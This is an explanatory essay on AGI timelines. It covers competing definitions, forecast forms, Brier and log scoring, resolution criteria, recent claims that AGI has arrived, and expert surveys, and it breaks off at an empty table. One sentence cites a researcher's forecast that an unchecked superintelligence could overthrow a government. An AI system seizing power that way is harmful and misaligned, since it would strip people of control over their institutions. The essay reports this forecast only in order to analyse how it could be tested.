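# Can expert opinion settle whether human-level AI will come soon or never?

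## What do "soon" and "never" claim about human-level AI?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Researchers and companies more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means the same thing. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline, whether it gives one date or probabilities for many. Governments, schools and employers would plan differently for AGI in 2030 than for AGI in 2080, but few planners can check the technical arguments. Planners mostly encounter timelines as the opinions of presumed experts.

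In late 2026, those opinions range from the view that AGI already exists to the view that it can never be built. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters in September that he believes his company has already reached AGI, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which the podcaster Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, compares with much earlier expectations. The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks human-level AI may stay out of reach forever, according to a summary by his publisher, Taylor & Francis, *True human-level AI may be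 forever out of reach*. In an October survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% answered that AGI exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

### What counts as human-level

Part of this distance comes from the term "AGI". In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into two conditions: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. Neither condition settles how to measure "most". Half of all paid tasks, half of all working hours and half of all wages would give different thresholds. The threshold also depends on whether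 jobs such as bricklaying and nursing are included in the total.

Surveys of researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has two definitions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The other definition requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a far harder test and adds cost as a criterion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses the same name for both. This makes it easy to misread the much-quoted survey median of 2047, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) attributes to the harder definition.

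Some forecasters compare AI with the best humans rather than typical ones. They forecast Top human-Expert Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Sarma and colleagues describe as a system that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. An AI that only matched an ordinary tax lawyer would not qualify, because it would have to match the best tax lawyers, the best chemists, and the best professionals in virtually every other field. The definition excludes manual work and largely ignores price, since the system only has to be able to automate almost all remote cognitive work given adequate resources.

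In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult", which they measure with tests adapted from human psychology. They divide intelligence into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about novel problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. A model that mastered the other nine abilities but could not store new memories would score 90 and fall short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and specialised professional know-how,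 and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

These definitions do not line up neatly from easy to hard. Suppose a system does the desk work of a good average accountant, translator or paralegal, but forgets by morning whatever it learned the day before and has no robot body. Someone who counts mainly office work might say it meets OpenAI's definition. It probably fails the Müller and Bostrom wording, since so many professions need hands, and it certainly fails TED-AI. It cannot score above 90 on the psychometric test. A different system with a perfect psychometric score might still be useless to a hospital or a law firm, because the tests cover what well-educated people commonly know and can do, and those employers pay for much more than that.

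Aguilera Briones tried something similar with real evidence, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric definitions and those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and AI has advanced considerably since, so the individual verdicts are worth little today. But the exercise still shows that the same evidence led to different answers under different definitions.

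Some critics conclude that the term "AGI" is hopeless. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that it lacks a precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a very poorly defined term" only days before Brockman's announcement. People also confuse how broad a system's abilities are with how strong they are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting text) were barely articulate but general. Someone who uses AGI to mean only breadth can therefore say it arrived several years ago.

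Whether human-level AI seems possible can depend on how it is defined. The mathematician David Bachman wrote one week that AGI was possible, meaning a model that can do anything a person might do at a computer terminal. The next week, Bachman's *Why AGI is impossible* reached the opposite conclusion. Bachman had learned nothing new about the machines, but had noticed that "anything" includes every task, even fine art. A forecast that uses a vague term is still useful if its author says which threshold it refers to. Otherwise, two forecasts with different dates may not conflict.

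### Which moment the date refers to

Two people who share a definition of human-level AI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is deployed when widely used products and workplaces adopt it. Society changes when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, and economists tend to forecast when the economy will change, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

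Suppose a laboratory has a working system in 2029, firms need until 2037 to reorganise their offices around it, and employment statistics don't change until 2046. Both forecasts would then be correct. Delays this long have happened before. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take so long, because software spreads over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

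So this way of reconciling the researcher and the economist works only if a lag of about fifteen years is believable. Anyone who expects AGI to transform the economy within two years of its invention has to conclude that one of them is wrong.

### The forms a forecast can take

The simplest forecast is a single date. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best humans, by 2030. Readers can't tell from a date alone whether the author is nearly certain or making a best guess.

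Giving a probability by a date is more informative than saying "soon" or "never". Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will rapidly speed up its own improvement (an "intelligence explosion") and as a result become more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil on Patel's podcast, puts the chance above 50%. Both are estimating the same event by the same deadline, so they disagree about what is likely to happen rather than about definitions.

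A full distribution gives, for every year t, the probability F(t) that human-level AI arrives by the end of that year. F cannot fall as t increases, and the median is the year in which it reaches 0.5. F may level off below 1, and the difference is the probability of "never". If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI never comes, their F levels off at 0.8. Their forecast still has a median, but it has no average date because "never" has no year to put into the average.

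The median alone can mislead because it doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. One forecaster might put the probability of human-level AI at 5% by 2030 and 95% by 2050, another at 35% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, and both could name 2040 as the median. The second has far more reason to worry about this decade. Erdil's forecasts show a somewhat similar pattern, with a median of 2040 for full automation and a one-in-five chance of something drastic before 2029, although these are two different events.

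Some forecasts are conditional. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development (summarised in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If the laboratories do slow down, a year without such a superintelligence will not count against this forecast.

In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was "coming very, very soon", a remark that Hanna and Bender quote at the start of their essay. Because he gave no date, nobody can say nearly two years later that he was wrong. Hassabis also said "soon", but he specified two to three years.

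Sceptical forecasts also vary in strength. "Not by this method" is a claim about a technique, usually large language models, and it leaves the date open because someone may find a better technique next year. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet about 66% thought it already exists or will within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must have given both answers.

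"Not this century" means that F(2100), the probability of AGI by 2100, is close to zero. It is compatible with AGI in 2101. A late median doesn't imply it. Sarma and colleagues report a survey median of 2116 for the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation. That median implies less than even odds by 2100, but not that the odds are close to zero.

"Never" means that F stays at zero, or very near it, for good. It implies "not this century", which implies "not soon", but neither implication holds in reverse, so a good argument that Hassabis is too hasty does little to support Denning. Writers often confuse "not soon" with "never". The headline of Sammons (2026), *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, is unqualified, but according to the article's summary line, AGI "isn't happening any time soon, if ever".

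### Four senses of "never"

Denning makes the strongest kind of "never" claim, that human-level AI is impossible in principle. A computer can work only on what has been encoded in a physical form it can process. Denning argues that much of human competence is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words, such as common sense, a feel for a situation, or a violinist's skill. He concludes that this knowledge resists encoding and that machines cannot acquire it. If he is right, no amount of money or time will produce human-level AI, at least on digital computers. Assessing his claim requires examining the argument's premises, and new AI models matter only to the extent that they bear on those premises.

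Human-level AI could also be possible in principle but impossible in practice. Perhaps nothing in physics or logic rules it out, but it would take more energy, computing power or training data than people will ever be able to supply. This is a claim about quantities, and it weakens whenever these resources get cheaper or someone finds a method that needs less of them. Bachman's argument is partly of this kind. Models improve through training that rewards good answers, but Bachman thinks there will never be a consistent reward to train on in fine art, because professionals do not agree on what is good.

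But Bachman also makes a weaker claim, that present methods can't reach AGI, when he writes that top-grade writing will be very hard to reach "with current training paradigms". Denning makes a similar claim when he says that scaling up language models will not give them human culture. Experiments can provide fairly direct evidence for or against such claims, but the claims support "never" only if we also assume that nobody will find another method. Arguments for "never" often leave that assumption unstated.

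Finally, someone can say "never" because they expect a permanent worldwide ban, or a war that destroys the chip industry for good, even if they believe engineers could otherwise build human-level AI next year. A temporary or local obstacle isn't enough to justify "never". Christiano wants laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets, and Shapira, in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, lists a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But a pause is temporary, and a ban in one country binds only that country. Sarma and colleagues think public backlash, regulation or tight credit could bring another "winter", in which research stalls for years, though AI has recovered from winters before.

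A forecaster can hold several of these at once. A 20% probability of "never" might consist of 2% for impossibility in principle and 18% for a lasting ban. A reader who saw only the total could easily mistake the forecaster for a follower of Denning.

### What a probability means for an event that happens once

Erdil's 20% is a degree of confidence. It means being as sure of the event as of drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red. A weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain can be checked against many similar days, but human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so there are no repeated cases to check Erdil's figure against.

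A bet makes this more exact. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AI more competent than any human expert emerges from an intelligence explosion before 2029, and nothing otherwise. The ticket is worth $20 to Erdil, who puts the chance at 20%, and more than $50 to Kokotajlo. If Erdil sold it to Kokotajlo for $35, each would expect to come out at least $15 ahead.

Degrees of confidence are personal, but they must be consistent. Suppose someone gives the event a 30% chance of happening and an 80% chance of not happening. That person should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and $80 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they will have spent $110 to receive $100. To avoid such a sure loss, the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

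Frequencies do matter when judging many forecasts by the same person. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in five of the events they gave a 20% probability, on any subject, happened, and likewise for their other probabilities. A single outcome shows much less. If the event hasn't happened by 2029, that won't show that Erdil's 20% was correct or that Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50% was foolish, since events with a probability of 60% fail to happen two times in five.

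A forecast can matter even if it is below 50%. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo did not think the gap between their numbers was huge, because society needs a plan in either case. Anyone who literally means "never" should be willing to sell a version of the ticket with no expiry date for one cent. Sammons's "if ever" suggests a slightly higher price, because it leaves open the possibility that human-level AI will arrive.

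## What would show such a forecast right or wrong?

A forecast that names a date fails if the date passes and the predicted event hasn't happened. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of public predictions, lists this as a miss. Masayoshi Son's "very, very soon" can't fail this way, because it has no date.

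"Never" has the opposite problem from an undated "soon," which can be confirmed but not refuted. One machine that meets the definition would refute "never," but no wait is long enough to confirm it, because somebody could still build the machine later. If Peter Denning is right that human-level AI is out of reach, no observation will ever prove it, so the lack of such proof doesn't count against him. "Not this century" is easier to test because it has a deadline in 2100.

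A forecast needs a definition as well as a date. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition, so nobody knows what would count as a hit. This is odd, because Benaich grades the previous year's predictions every autumn and counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so if Benaich marks it correct next year because OpenAI's president already believes it, a reader who disagrees will have no stated criterion to cite.

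The blogger Scott Alexander makes a forecast that is easier to prove wrong in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. People could still argue over whether a system is "intelligent enough" for a job that no employer has given it, but they would be arguing about a particular system and particular jobs.

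### Making a vague claim checkable

Most public claims about AGI look more like Son's than like Alexander's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest a way to extract testable predictions from them. They count as a prediction anything that narrows down what we should expect to see. For a vague claim, that means asking what machines would do, or fail to do, if it were true. Some claims already specify this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it would convince human judges in conversation that it was a person, and Armstrong and Sotala see no need to reword his prediction.

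In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that no machine can equal a human mind. For any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, a mathematician can build a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system can't prove it, so it is true. Lucas held that people can see that it is true, while a machine built on the system cannot. His conclusion that machines will never equal human minds gives engineers nothing to look for in the meantime. Armstrong and Sotala replace it with a weaker claim, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it somehow. Engineers can check that, and it is more likely to be true because it claims less.

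The new claim no longer shows whether AGI is possible, and Lucas might well disown it. Armstrong and Sotala accept this as long as the reasons for believing the original claim also support the new one. But they warn against the temptation to make an opponent's claim so strong that it is easy to refute, or one's own so weak that it can't be refuted.

Sometimes a claim about AI leaves hardly anything to test. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. But as Armstrong and Sotala observe, his result allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it doesn't support a forecast that human-level AI will never come.

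Vague dates need similar treatment. To compare old predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the middle answer from a group of experts. "Between 2030 and 2050" becomes 2040. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" described a range or a final date. Said in 2012, "within thirty years" means 2027 if it describes a range and 2042 if it gives a final date, so a forecaster who doesn't specify leaves others to choose between dates fifteen years apart.

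### Scoring a forecast

Suppose three people forecast whether human-level AI, under an agreed definition, will arrive by the end of 2030. Ana says 90%, Ben says 40% and Carol, who believes it will never arrive, says 0%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if human-level AI arrives by then and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If 2030 ends without human-level AI, Ana scores 0.9² = 0.81, Ben 0.4² = 0.16 and Carol a perfect 0. If it arrives, Ana scores 0.1² = 0.01, Ben 0.6² = 0.36 and Carol 1, the worst possible score.

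Because the Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose the score were instead the plain distance, with lower still better. Ben believes 40%. If he announces a probability q, his expected score is 0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.4 + 0.2q. That is lowest when q is 0, so Ben would do best to pretend that he agrees with Carol. With squaring, it is 0.24 + (q − 0.4)², which is lowest when he announces 40%.

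The logarithmic score is the other common choice. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and charges minus its natural logarithm. Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and build up a track record, used a log score to compare AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters in late 2024. For our three people the two rules give these penalties:

| Forecast for 2030 | Brier, no arrival | Brier, arrival | Log, no arrival | Log, arrival |
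|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Ben, 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Carol, 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Carol's penalty is infinite because the log score's penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as the forecaster's stated chance approaches zero. If human-level AI arrived, her penalty would have been 4.6 had she said 1%, and 13.8 had she said one in a million. No later success can make up for an infinite penalty. The Brier score hardly distinguishes 0% from 1% (the penalties are 1 and 0.98). The log score seems closer to what a literal "never" means, because someone who gives an event no chance at all is saying that no evidence could ever make them expect it. Many people who say "never" would probably say 1% instead if they knew the log score would be used.

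Ana scores better than Ben if human-level AI arrives, and Carol does if it doesn't. Yet if the real chance was 40%, Ben's average Brier penalty would be 0.24, against 0.40 for Carol and 0.49 for Ana. After a single event, the best score nearly always goes to someone who was more confident than the evidence justified. It takes many events to identify forecasters like Ben, and Sarma and colleagues complain that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed.

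Dan is certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2050, so he also gives it a 0% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, he and Carol both get a perfect score of 0, although Dan expects it twenty years later and Carol doesn't expect it at all. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Carol's and Dan's claims both made it certain that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2030, so the ratio is 1 and the evidence can't favour either of them. It counts heavily against Ana, but people who treat a missed deadline as a victory for "never" are mistaken, because it supports Dan's forecast just as much as Carol's.

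Scoring the same forecaster at several dates helps somewhat. Suppose AGI by Alexander's definition arrives in 2031. His 25% for 2027 receives a penalty of 0.06, his 50% for 2034 receives 0.25 and his 75% for 2045 receives 0.06, an average of about 0.13. Carol would average 0.67. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2045, Alexander averages 0.29 and Carol 0. But Dan also averages 0, and he and Carol will stay tied until 2050.

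A forecast of human-level AI may take decades to check. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking at the smaller, earlier predictions that some forecasters also make, which can give some evidence that the person knows the subject. Correctly forecasting next year's test scores shows skill at that task, but it is much less certain that the skill extends to predicting a date decades away, because the errors that matter over twenty years may not show up in one.

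### How slowly "never" gains ground

Years without human-level AI can still raise the probability that it never comes, as long as it had some chance of arriving in each of those years. Suppose a person starts with a 20% probability that it never comes. They think that if it does come eventually, it has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already. Out of 1,000 possible futures, human-level AI never arrives in 200. It eventually arrives in the other 800, and each year it arrives in 5% of those where it hasn't yet.

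After ten years, 479 of the 800 are still waiting. Someone living through a quiet decade can't tell which kind of future they are in, so the probability of "never" is 200 out of 679, or about 29%. After fifty years only 62 of the 800 are left, and the probability is 200 out of 262, or about 76%. In general, after n quiet years it is

P(never) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ).

If human-level AI has still not arrived, the probability that it never will is 50% after 27 years and 98% after a century. That probability never reaches 100%, and it drops to zero if a machine arrives in year 101.

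These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. With a yearly chance of 1% instead of 5%, fifty years without human-level AI raise the probability of "never" from 20% to only 29%. If "never" starts at 2% and the yearly chance stays at 5%, it rises to 21%. A constant yearly chance is also a simplification. Someone who thinks human-level AI must come by the end of 2035 or not at all will conclude "never" if it hasn't arrived by then, while someone who expects it around 2080 will learn almost nothing from its absence. So a failed boom raises the probability of "never" most for people who expected the boom to succeed.

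### Who decides that it has arrived

All these calculations assume that everyone will recognize human-level AI when it comes. Forecasting sites can't assume that, so they write resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what observation would make a forecast true or false.

Some criteria are lists of tests. For Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

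- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, which test whether a reader can work out from common sense what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
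- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus also rules out four separate programs bolted together. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

These are concrete tests, but most of them soon stopped looking like tests of general intelligence. Metaculus has since retitled the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as reportedly met, all but the Atari game. He credited a different model with each: GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the exam. His tally therefore doesn't show that one system could do them all. The first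 test is also weak because it relies on an outside contest. Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, as "ambiguous".

Metaculus also has a stricter question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies for a play-money prediction market. It requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges deliberately try to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound. The machine must also assemble a model car. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that these criteria are too weak at 76%, though there were only seven of them. The way this market will resolve is more interesting than the estimate, because it depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

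The first Metaculus question also depends partly on opinion. A confident and credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve it. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gives opinion a much larger role. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale to customers that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as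 the equivalent human labor. Respondents forecast the year in which more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists, rather than the year in which it will first exist. They also estimate how likely that agreement is before 2100.

A large panel is a reasonable judge because nobody is going to test a machine on 90% of the tasks of every lawyer, actuary, editor and air-traffic controller. Somebody has to judge from incomplete evidence, and a large panel is harder to sway than one question-writer and two chosen friends. A panel can also notice when a system does very well on the published tests but badly in offices, while a list of tests from 2020 can't be adjusted for that without changing the question.

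The drawback is that LEAP's dates are forecasts of what experts will say. If a system meets both conditions in 2034 but the share of the panel that is convinced doesn't pass half until 2037, the answer is 2037. An excited panel could also agree too early. The panel of 2070 will consist largely of people whom nobody has recruited yet, so a forecaster has to guess who they will be. The definition can also shift, even within a single document. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the threshold as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

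Experts make the forecast, and a later vote of experts decides whether it was right, which is awkward for anyone who hopes expert opinion will settle when AGI comes. The vote is informative, since a majority of experts seldom agrees on something for no reason, but it can't be an independent check on the experts' forecasts.

### The claims that AGI is already here

In 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose made a forecast that avoided much of this trouble. *2025 in AI predictions* records that he expected one or more AI companies to claim they had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check whether a company has made such a claim. Roose's forecast came true, or very nearly, when Greg Brockman made his announcement in September 2026, and no one had to decide whether Brockman was correct.

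When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, replied on X with "AGI has arrived" and then mentioned that another 400,000 of his company's processors were about to come online, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. It was his second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* (2026) puts Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue at $96 billion, of which $89 billion came from data centers. Huang has an obvious interest in being believed, which doesn't make him wrong, but his claim can't be checked because his post doesn't define AGI.

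The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, answered both men by asking for a clear definition and convincing evidence that the model meets it, UNIAN reports. OpenAI did publish scores, which the Tribune lists as 98% on the hardest tier of an advanced mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer. The first two would have surprised almost anyone a few years ago. The third is more relevant for LEAP's purposes, but the tasks cover far less than the work of every desk occupation, and a system that fails more than a quarter of them still falls short of a 90th-percentile office worker.

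Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. That is a demanding standard, since most people can't do what Goertzel does either. UNIAN reports that Brockman expects people to look back in a few years on this moment and this model as the start of the AGI era. Read literally, this is another forecast of opinion, which a future poll could settle.

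A more careful case had appeared in February, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. As Johnson summarises their argument for the university, general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work the way a brain does or exceed human ability, since no individual person would pass if all this were required. The four scholars sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving; and revolutionary discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They hold that current models have reached the first two. For the first level, they can point to a March 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often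 than they identified the actual humans.

The argument depends on treating machines and people alike. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a passage in which the four write that we don't open other people's heads to verify that they understand. We infer it from what people say and do. The four think that if this evidence is good enough for a colleague, it should be good enough for a machine.

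Some critics accept this kind of evidence but say there isn't enough of it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that tests measure narrow skills under tidy conditions, that companies train their models to pass them, and that AGI originally meant coping flexibly with new situations. They describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, the people hedged and the models stayed confident. This seems the best part of their reply, because the difference would matter on the job and a test could show that a later model had overcome it. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years, but that measures deployment rather than capability.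 Their remark that AI's mathematical proofs mainly recombine known techniques predates Astra and is less convincing now.

Others complain that the definition shifts. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that the *Nature* article first describes general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then calls it bias when a critic counts tasks that involve moving a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. A reader can accept that AI has general intelligence, in the sense of broad competence, and still not think that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter or the one used by LEAP.

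The most radical replies deny that behaviour can be sufficient evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, asks us to imagine an enormous look-up table that lists a good answer to every possible question. Its output would be perfect, but nobody would call it intelligent. When another reader asked whether any performance could persuade him on its own, Maudlin answered "No, of course not." He would want to know how the machine produced it. Vannacci (2026) argues similarly in *AI and the human mind*. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we do know that language models work by predicting text, and he thinks this explains everything they do. Before calling a system AGI, he would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

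Vannacci says that AGI is not impossible in principle, but it is hard to see how any machine could meet his standard. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, and that would be true even of a system that cured cancer, so engineers could never demonstrate AGI under this standard. Armstrong and Sotala met the same difficulty with some versions of the Chinese Room, John Searle's argument that a program which shuffles symbols doesn't understand them. No observation of behaviour could refute those versions, even if a machine behaved exactly like a person.

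The asymmetry from the start of this section therefore has an exception. One machine can refute "never" only if the person who says it has agreed that performance would count. A forecast that no machine will ever do a radiologist's job could be proved wrong in any year. But if the claim is that no machine will ever truly understand an X-ray, hospitals could replace all their radiologists and neither side would have to concede. Maudlin and Vannacci may be right about intelligence, but their objections have little bearing on forecasts about what machines will be able to do, because a look-up table that did everyone's accounts would put as many accountants out of work as an intelligent machine would.

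### What a public bet can settle

Two people who make a bet have to agree on the criteria before they know the answer. The best-known bet about AI began in 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet has its own rules for the test, so GPT-4.5's 73% in a separate experiment did not decide it. Forecasters on Metaculus at one point gave a machine about an 88% chance of passing before 2030, according to Manifold's *AGI When?*. The Manifold market pays out on a demanding Turing test, although its title suggests that it forecasts the date of AGI.

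The wager will settle whether a computer passed this test in time, but it can't settle much about human-level AI. A system could pass and still be bad at bookkeeping, while another could do every desk job in the country and lose Kurzweil the bet because its makers had trained it never to pretend to be a person. The meaning of the test has also changed since the bet was made. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the Turing test as defunct and calls for a new one. If Kapor wins, a machine might still pass in 2031, so his win would be very little evidence for "never".

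At even stakes, it makes sense for anyone who is more than 50% confident in a forecast to bet on it, so Kurzweil's wager alone doesn't show whether he was 55% or 99% sure. Unequal stakes reveal more about a bettor's confidence. "Never" is particularly awkward to bet on, because the person who backs it can lose but can never collect. A practical version needs a deadline, which turns it into a bet on a claim such as "not by 2050".

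Bettors who can't agree on a test can bet on opinion instead, as LEAP does with its panel. In 2024 Alexander agreed to a bet on whether two years of new evidence would turn superforecasters, who leaned towards a natural origin for COVID-19, towards a laboratory leak. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (August 2026), he announced that the latest poll had barely moved and that he had won $250,000. He admitted that he had been betting only partly on where the virus came from, and at least as much on his belief that decisive evidence rarely turns up so late and that people rarely change their minds without it.

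## What do surveyed experts expect?

AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI can change quickly. In the summer of 2022, researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. Fourteen months later, researchers in another survey by the group gave 2047 as the date. When asked a slightly different question in that second survey, researchers gave 2116.

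### The polls behind the familiar dates

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom used their easier definition of HLMI to survey four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

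AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It uses the harder definition of HLMI, which covers every task and includes cost, and tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the next two.

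| Survey | Replies | Target | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
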